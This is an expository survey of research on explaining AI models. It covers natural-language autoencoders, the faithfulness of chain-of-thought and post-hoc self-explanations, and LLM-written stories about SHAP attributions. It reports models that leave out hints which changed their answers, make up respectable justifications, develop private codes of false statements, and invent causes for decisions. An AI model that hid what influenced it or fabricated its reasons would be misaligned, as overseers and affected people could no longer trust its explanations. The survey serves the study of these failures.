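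Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out a mismatch between what a reader takes an explanation to mean and what the model represents. Suppose we take a working NLA, swap the words "Texas" and "Ohio" in everything the verbaliser writes, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. The reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person who reads the explanations will now think the model is representing Ohio when it is representing Texas.

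In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), small NLAs trained on artificial texts developed private codes in all five standard runs. They made false statements that their reconstructor had learned to rely on, and a separately trained reconstructor recovered much less information from those statements. There is less evidence of private codes in full-sized NLAs. Denamganaï tested the reconstructors for Qwen and Gemma on each other's explanations. Qwen's reconstructor was no better than Gemma's at recognising true accounts from Qwen, but Gemma's reconstructor was better with accounts from Gemma in some tests.

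Dingeto also tested the released NLA for Qwen by replacing 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive, but most of the details in these explanations seem to have little effect on the reconstruction score.

The explanations can still be right about what a model is doing. The calculator case held up when the researchers checked it with another method, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses for such checks. Šekrst and Geld think this is sound advice for ordinary behaviour but least helpful for hidden goals and deception, where a good independent check may not exist. They suggest listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and marking those about its role as hypotheses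 until someone tests them by changing the activation.

### Two proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues try to improve the reward. The standard reconstructor makes one guess, which can leave useful information unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and an explanation correctly narrows this down to left or right. The average direction is zero in both cases, so any single guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2 with or without the explanation. The verbaliser therefore gets no credit for narrowing down the direction.

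Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, knowing that the answer is left or right settles the matter. The reward measures how well the explanation helps at many noise levels. This table compares the results with those of the standard method:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per explanation, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
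|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The explanations remained about as useful for predicting a text's topic and continuation, but results for predicting the model's behaviour were mixed. Flow-NLA is a clear improvement, but most claims were still unsupported. It still rewards text that helps to recover an activation, which can include false claims. Language models did all the judging, and the evaluation compared claims with the input text, not with the model's processing.

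Dingeto changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, small additional predictors try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. This is called decodability supervision, and Dingeto's version is RECAP. On the artificial texts, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly nearly 100% of the time, and the private codes disappeared.

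The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. An NLA's claims that a word had appeared in the recent text were right 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without it. A probe was more reliable. Given one true and one false claim from the NLA, it would rate the true one higher about 96% of the time with RECAP and 82% without it.

Dingeto then simulated someone who inserts a false word into an explanation while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The best edits avoided about 87% of the usual drop in the score. The probe still distinguished false words from true ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% of the time without it, which is no better than guessing. For the facts that RECAP covers, a user could therefore use the probe to check claims that the NLA generates.

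The check works only for facts that someone chose before or during training, so it is poorly suited to finding a motive nobody thought of. Adding it to a finished model requires further training, and Dingeto has not tried it on a large model. Even a correct reading shows only what information a model stores. In Pythia-160M, altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour, so a true statement about those facts would not have explained its output.

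## Can a language model explain its own answers?

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it for one. The reply, which researchers call a self-explanation, is ordinary prose that anyone can read.

A language model can explain an answer before or after giving it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps and then gives its answer. It generates each token from all the text so far, so the steps can influence the answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, put them in a separate reasoning trace before the reply. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after the answer. It can't have influenced the answer, though it may still correctly describe what did.

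Even reasoning written before the answer may be a false or incomplete account of how the model reached it, because much of the model's computation takes place in its activations and never appears as text.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Researchers usually test a model's explanations of its own answers by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as a suggestion that a particular answer was correct. The models, including GPT-3.5, often changed their answers to match. Their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the new answers and didn't mention the bias.

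Reasoning models do better on this test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added the opinion of a "Stanford professor" to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where it changed the model's answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary model from the same company. But when a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model of either kind gave this as its reason for switching.

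Chua and Evans suspect that the way ordinary models are trained is part of the cause. Developers often reward these models for the quality of the whole response, and a response that defers to a professor looks worse than a confident argument. When the researchers used GPT-4o in place of the scoring system, it preferred responses that didn't mention the professor. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the real scoring systems.

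The rate at which models acknowledge hints varies a lot between tests. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six types on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Part of the variation comes from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

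Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young thinks this shows that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a user who reads only the reply will usually miss the hint's influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with cues that favoured one option. Every model's reasoning was less likely to acknowledge the preference when the cue was implicit, or when it appeared in a tool's output rather than in the user's message. Agents get much of their information from tools, so tests that put the cue in the user's message may make their reasoning look more complete than it is.

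### Reasoning that changes the answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both kinds of self-explanation at once. They asked three reasoning models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." Each question had an item that appeared in over 99% of normal answers, which for this example was Einstein. They then inserted into the reasoning trace a sentence that gave a reason to avoid the item. Some reasons were extreme, such as hating humans, and others were milder, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name.

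The expected items now appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason. This is good evidence that the text of a reasoning trace can affect the answer. The researchers then asked why the item was missing. This table shows how often the models gave the inserted reason:

| Model | Extreme reason | Milder reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
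| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models usually made up a more respectable reason, such as wanting to include a range of scientific fields. The models hadn't written the inserted sentences themselves, so they might be more open about reasoning they had written. Still, a post-hoc explanation can be false even when the true reason is written in the trace.

A model's stated reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, often on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the reverse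 question 126 times out of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if its answers consistently contradicted each other and fitted a general bias towards yes or no. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for the best version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers acknowledge that the contradictions could also arise because rewording a question changes the facts a model recalls. In that case the reasoning could be inconsistent between questions but faithful within each one.

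*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example. A model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times out of 30.

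### Which influences do models fail to mention?

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding factors that a model's explanations leave out, without deciding in advance what to look for. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

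To do this systematically, a language model lists the concepts in a question, such as gender or age, and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing. The effect of a concept C is

CE(C) = average over c′ of D( P(answer | C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | original) )

where P stands for the probabilities of the possible answers, c′ is a new value of the concept, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the change leaves the probabilities as they were and grows as they move apart. The researchers also measure how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across concepts.

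One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The models had to say who was "generally incompetent" or answer that this was undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
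| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and said the evidence was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed any mention of the men's wealth, both frequently picked the man who had asked for help, although the evidence was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think safety training had taught the models to be careful when a question mentions social groups. If so, the models gave a false explanation for their sensible caution.

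On 30 questions of this kind, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The ranking is very uncertain with so few questions, and a higher score doesn't mean the omissions are less harmful. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of the model's caution.

On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, ranging from 0.30 to 0.50. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed, the concept with the largest effect on Claude's answer was her mental state on arrival, which its explanations never mentioned. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. Because the method changes one concept at a time, it can misjudge correlated concepts.

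### Normalised simulatability gain

A self-explanation that leaves things out may still help someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such explanations help for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted the original model's answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation.

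The raw gain in accuracy is hard to compare between tests, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can't improve by more than five points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, A₀ is the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. A rise from 90% to 93% is also a 30% gain, because both rises remove 30% of the errors. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

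The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. Except for the moral dilemmas, which they handled separately, the changed question in each pair came from a real record that differed from the original in at most two respects. This avoids implausible combinations, such as a patient whose test results contradict each other.

Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. In raw terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even a perfect explanation couldn't produce a 100% gain, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For two models, the researchers estimated maximum gains of 78% and 91% but measured only about 35%, so this randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

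Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the model's next answer wrong after reading the explanation. One came from GPT-5.2, in a dilemma where a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the principle still implied continuing straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A preference for saving women would fit both choices, though two answers aren't enough to establish it.

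Explanations of moral dilemmas were the least useful, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. The misleading explanations didn't generally seem to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, for example, changing education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing race or sex made little difference.

### Do models know something that outsiders don't?

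An explanation might help because it contains sensible reasoning about heart disease, not because it draws on information about how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer.

The models' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. So another model's explanations could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The researchers take the remainder as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from the model's access to its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which have no such trace, also had a small advantage.

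Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviour in realistic conversations and got less encouraging results. They used an AI agent that looks for surprising responses, then edits the prompt to find out what causes them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

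The researchers asked two models to explain behaviour like this and gave the explanations to five predictors, which had to judge whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. Outputs from sparse autoencoders and from tools that translate activations into prose didn't help a predictor either.

The researchers then trained the models on tens of thousands of explanations from such investigations. After this training, the models' self-explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

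It worked better to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always said that removing a hint would change its answer, while a much larger Qwen model nearly always said it would not. Training improved both, and on most of the tests they reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But when two small models were compared, each learned to predict the other as well as it could predict itself, so they seem to have learned about behaviour from examples, as any observer could.

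Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results may come from differences between the tasks. A decision about a short medical record has a few obvious candidate causes, and a model can plausibly describe how it weighs them. A strange mistake in a long conversation may depend on a detail that neither the model nor the reader identifies as important.

### The choice of changed question

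Hong and Roth showed how much the result depends on which changed questions researchers use. They created seven sets of changed questions from the same general-knowledge questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. The other four replaced a key term, changed a word such as "all" to "some", added a relevant fact, or overturned an assumption in the question.

Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. Each row below covers 100 questions, and the last column applies the formula for normalised gain to Hong and Roth's figures:

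| Changed question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% | 25% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% | 17% |
| Changes "all", "some" or similar | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| Overturns an assumption | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 2% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −5% |

The explanations would look quite useful if tested only on the first kind of question, and slightly harmful if tested only on the last. These differences could easily be due to chance, since each represents only a few answers. Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

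The volunteers' comments suggest why some explanations didn't help. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but were often unsure when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't addressed. Some explanations led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

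Hong and Roth also had two language models make predictions, and the most useful set of questions differed between them. On the questions with added facts, the stronger model had little room to improve because it was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, compared with 41% for the weaker one. For both models, chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations were about equally helpful.

### Reasoning compared with attributions

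*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* came to a different conclusion about the two kinds of self-explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The comparison included feature attributions turned into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". This table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models:

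| Explanation | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

A sentence chosen by an attribution method was more useful than the justification the model wrote after answering. Rewriting the attribution in more fluent prose removed most of its usefulness.

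The large gain from chain-of-thought reasoning comes partly from the task. In one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine, and the new question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage didn't mention an Eastern office, so the predictor correctly expected the model not to answer. That fact would help predict any competent model's response. Reasoning from the Llama model raised accuracy by 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's own answers, and by 18 points on average when it predicted the other two models' answers.

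### Prediction and the internal process

Part of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. Researchers who plant hints want the explanation to mention what changed the answer. The two groups can judge the same model differently and both be right, because its explanations could usually help an observer predict its answers about medical records but still omit a professor's opinion that changed one of them.

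A false explanation can help a reader predict a model's outputs, even on changed inputs. Suppose a language model decides loan applications by postcode, but its explanation cites income. If the high-income applicants in the test also live in the favoured postcodes, a reader who believes the explanation will predict the decisions well. The same reader will wrongly predict approval for a high-income applicant who lives elsewhere.

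A true explanation can also fail to help the reader predict the model. In the first section, for example, the real reason for refusing a 25-year-old a loan led the reader to a wrong prediction about a 45-year-old. If the reader could already predict the model perfectly, even a complete account of its internal process would not raise the score.

Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency between a model's reasoning and its answers "behavioural faithfulness". They consider it necessary, but not sufficient, for faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Hong and Roth likewise don't claim that the explanations in their study describe the model's internal decision process.

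Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores hints has nothing to acknowledge. Acknowledgement rates can also mislead if researchers look only at cases where the hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 explain other models' verdicts on personal disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. It attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, including those the models would have reached anyway. It would have scored perfectly on the usual test, even though its explanations didn't distinguish verdicts that depended on the opinion from those that didn't.

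An average improvement in predicting a model's behaviour is relevant evidence for someone who wants to know how the model will treat similar cases. It is much less reassuring to someone looking for a hidden motive, who needs the explanation to be right when the model might have a reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only settings without an obvious incentive to mislead.

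Another option is to ask the model for a claim we can check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose small input edits that would change their own answers, then tested whether the edits worked. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the success rate. A successful edit is solid evidence about how the model treats one changed input, but not about its internal process.

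## Does turning an explanation into a story help the reader?

Language models can also explain the outputs of other models. Typically, a conventional model predicts something from a table of data, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. SHAP, the method that divides an output among the inputs, then gives each input a positive or negative score. A language model turns these scores into a narrative explanation, connected prose that presents the output as the result of reasons or causes.

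Turning an explanation into a written story is meant to help people who can't read a SHAP chart. But *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found that rewriting attributions in fluent prose removed most of their usefulness for predicting a model's answers. Unlike a model's self-explanation, though, this kind of story has a source we can check it against.

### From a SHAP table to a paragraph

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, give the example of a model that predicts whether a football team will have the "Man of the Match". For one team, it predicted a probability of 55%. A language model received the inputs with the largest SHAP values, including these two:

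| Input | SHAP value | This team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.134 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Attempts at goal | −0.051 | 8 | 12.3 |

The two goals raised the predicted probability by 13.4 percentage points, and the low number of attempts reduced it by 5.1. This is what the language model made of the table:

| Statement in the paragraph | Is it in the table? |
|---|---|
| The team's 2 goals were one of the main reasons for the prediction | Yes |
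| The goals boosted the team's chances of winning the award | No, the table is only about the prediction |
| This is logical, because goals are key to a team's performance and help a player stand out | No |
| The team made only 8 attempts, which is below average, and this lowered the probability | Yes |
| More attempts usually indicate a more dominant performance | No |

The researchers had asked for additions like these in their prompt, which told the language model to suggest why each input might have had its effect. They call these suggestions assumptions. An assumption can be true of football but wrong about the model being explained. For example, that model might rely on goals only because teams that score more usually win, and the award usually goes to someone on the winning team.

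Some stories also add events. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced XAIstories, which GPT-4 writes. One is about an unemployed tenant who asked for a loan of 750 Deutschmarks to pay for education. According to the story, the applicant lived in "their own house", which contradicts the data, and "recently took a loan" of 750 marks, which turns the request into a past event. It ends with several factors that "tipped the balance" towards a refusal, although SHAP values are added up and have no order.

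Other stories give the model motives. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes one in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 tells a refused applicant that a low bank balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments over time". The model that refused the application had no concerns. It was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees.

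### What readers thought of the stories

Martens and colleagues showed their stories to 66 people without training in data science, who found them convincing in 93% of cases. These participants saw the data behind each prediction but not the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether a story sounded right. Thirty-six data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, found the stories convincing in 78% of cases. Only 39% of them said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to do this for a general audience. Five objected to the assumptions, which one described as "postulating beyond the facts".

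A separate survey used photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled. For instance, the classifier labelled a lighthouse as a missile, but changed its answer when the researchers blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud looked like the trail of a missile launch. The 82 participants first wrote their own explanations, then rated GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own 75% of the time. When GPT-4 had no information about the blurring, the figure was still 67%. Most of the stories' appeal therefore didn't depend on evidence about the classifier.

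Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension. They asked 68 people questions about a model that assesses loan applicants, using a story for half of the questions and a SHAP plot for the other half:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changing two inputs would affect the decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
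| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Decide on the loan (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The second is the best evidence in favour of stories, because predicting the effect of a change is a real test of understanding. The first is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary, so participants who read a story had already seen something close to the answer. Each question also concerned a different applicant, and some cases may have been easier than others.

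*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) focuses on whether the prose is accurate and suits its users. Its Narrator, based on GPT-4o, can stay very close to the scores. From a table about a house, it wrote that the 2,090-square-foot living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400. Users can give the Narrator a few stories of their own to imitate.

A second program, the Grader, uses GPT-4o to score the results. Without examples, the Narrator scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for matching the desired style. With five handwritten examples, its style score rose to 3.6 and its accuracy score fell to 3.1. The best compromise was one handwritten example and three generated ones that the Grader had already approved, which scored 3.7 for style and 3.8 for accuracy.

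Some of the lost accuracy came from grading errors. The Grader rejected a correct story about a mushroom, and probably penalised phrases such as "larger file size" because it had no information about what size was normal. Zytek and colleagues didn't test the stories on readers, so their results cover the quality of the text but not its usefulness.

### Checking the rank, sign and value of each input

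Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues developed a more detailed check. A second language model, without access to the SHAP table, extracts three things about each input from the story: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value. A program then compares these with the table and calculates the share that are correct. For example, if a story about four inputs swaps the first two, its rank accuracy is 50%. The calculation excludes values that the story doesn't mention.

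The researchers tried the check on 60 stories based on deliberately scrambled tables, and it found errors in all of them. It also flagged eight of 60 stories written by people, seven of which did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording.

They then reversed the order and signs of the inputs in the tables and asked four language models to write stories from them. Depending on the model, between 15% and 31% of the signs in the stories matched the true table, whereas stories that followed the reversed tables would have matched almost none. The models had often written what was plausible instead of what the table showed, for instance that failing classes in the past makes a student less likely to pass.

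In that experiment, the sensible answer was usually also the true one. But prediction models sometimes use inputs in surprising ways, and then the same habit produces errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured this with five language models and 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. Each story had to explain the three most important inputs:

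| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two small models at the bottom copied most values correctly but got the direction of influence wrong (a sign error) about a quarter of the time. In 86% of all sign errors, the story presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods".

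For example, in one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini wrote that it counted against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the sign of the most important input was correct for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

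Other errors occurred when nothing in the table supported the decision. For a third of the students, the three most important inputs all pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then invented problems, so students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past".

Better language models make fewer of these mistakes, and all five in this study are well behind the best now available. But the check covers only part of what a reader learns from a story. The story about "concerns" scored 100% for rank, sign and value. It also advised the applicant to ask for a repayment period closer to 18 months than 48, and perhaps for a smaller loan. The prompt had requested advice, but the SHAP values don't show whether either change would lead to approval. Loan size wasn't among the three inputs with SHAP values in the prompt.

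### Stories that go through several drafts

The same check can guide revisions. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system in which one language model writes a story and another extracts the ranks, signs and values from it. A program then lists the mismatches, and the first model revises the story.

The experiment started with 100 stories by an older DeepSeek model, chosen as the least accurate of four sets to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of stories with at least one error fell from 30 to 6 and then to 3. Adding a critic that explained how to fix each error worked less well in this experiment, leaving nine stories with errors.

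Another critic checked the text for awkward transitions and other problems with flow. When He and Martens included it, rank accuracy dropped on four of the five datasets. Fluency and accuracy can conflict, as they did in Explingo.

The improvement from 30 to 3 is large, but the system graded its final stories with the same kind of check it had used to correct them. The system did not verify the assumptions, so a story could pass with all its invented causes still in it.

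### Five tasks with language models as readers

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether good prose improves performance on a task. They trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain its forecasts. Explanations produced this way had scored highly in earlier research.

The readers in this study were not people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also made all 2,730 judgements, across five experiments. In nearly every comparison, they had the inputs and SHAP values whether or not they saw the prose:

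| Task | Correct without prose | Correct with prose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five earlier cases, with or without prose | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a normal forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
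| Recognise that a forecast from manipulated inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The researchers manipulated the inputs by making past electricity use look unusually low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. The forecasting model processed these figures as usual, and the prose described its calculations as if nothing were wrong. With the prose, the judges noticed the problem half as often. They were also slightly more likely to accept normal forecasts, so the prose seems to have made them less suspicious in general.

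Prose may still be useful despite the other results. With only 60 weeks of test data, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, particularly for predicting changes, where accuracy rose by 4.6 points. There was also little reason to expect an explanation to help with the first task, because an accurate account of how a model reached a forecast may not show how wrong the forecast is.

In the first experiment, adding prose did not significantly raise the judges' confidence. Their confidence averaged 3.33 out of 5 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs, and 3.81 when they also had SHAP values and figures on the model's past accuracy. With prose as well, it averaged 3.92, an increase of only 0.11 (p = 0.62).

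The second experiment repeated this comparison and added a placebo, prose about a different week's forecast. Confidence was 3.81 without prose, 3.95 with the right prose and 3.90 with the wrong prose. This time the increase with the right prose was significant (p = 0.002), and the increase with the wrong prose was just short of significance (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. That may be true, since they found no significant difference between the two kinds of prose, but the effects are small and the results don't exclude an effect of content.

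### People who felt they understood more

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a more positive result with human readers. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, they showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps, once with a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" 3.61 out of 5 on average without the text and 3.96 with it. Their trust in the model's predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

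The researchers didn't test whether participants had understood anything correctly. They point out that the text may have helped people understand the charts or only created an illusion of understanding, and their data fit both possibilities. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so some of them may have skimmed the text.

Some of the added trust may have come from information that wasn't in the pictures. The largest gain in reported understanding, 0.53 points, was for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. The text with it mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This improvement is a good reason to trust the system more, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

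These results are compatible with those of Lukassen and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. People can feel that they understand a model better without getting better at predicting it or noticing its errors. The readers also differed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 could already read a table of SHAP values, so prose that repeated the table added little. Someone who can't interpret a chart might learn a lot from the same prose, which would fit the comprehension results for XAIstories. Neither study shows how much of the participants' extra confidence was justified.

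### Why a connected story persuades

Lukassen and colleagues compare their placebo result with a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had only a few copies to make, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. This empty reason stopped working when the person had more copies to make. People may likewise examine a story about their own loan more carefully than one in an online survey.

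The order of information also affects how people judge it. In 1988, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had volunteers act as jurors in a murder case. Everyone heard the same evidence, but the researchers arranged each side's evidence either as a story or witness by witness. When only the prosecution's evidence formed a story, 78% of the volunteers chose a guilty verdict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did. A language model that arranges SHAP values into a story could similarly change how convincing they seem, even if it adds no false statements.

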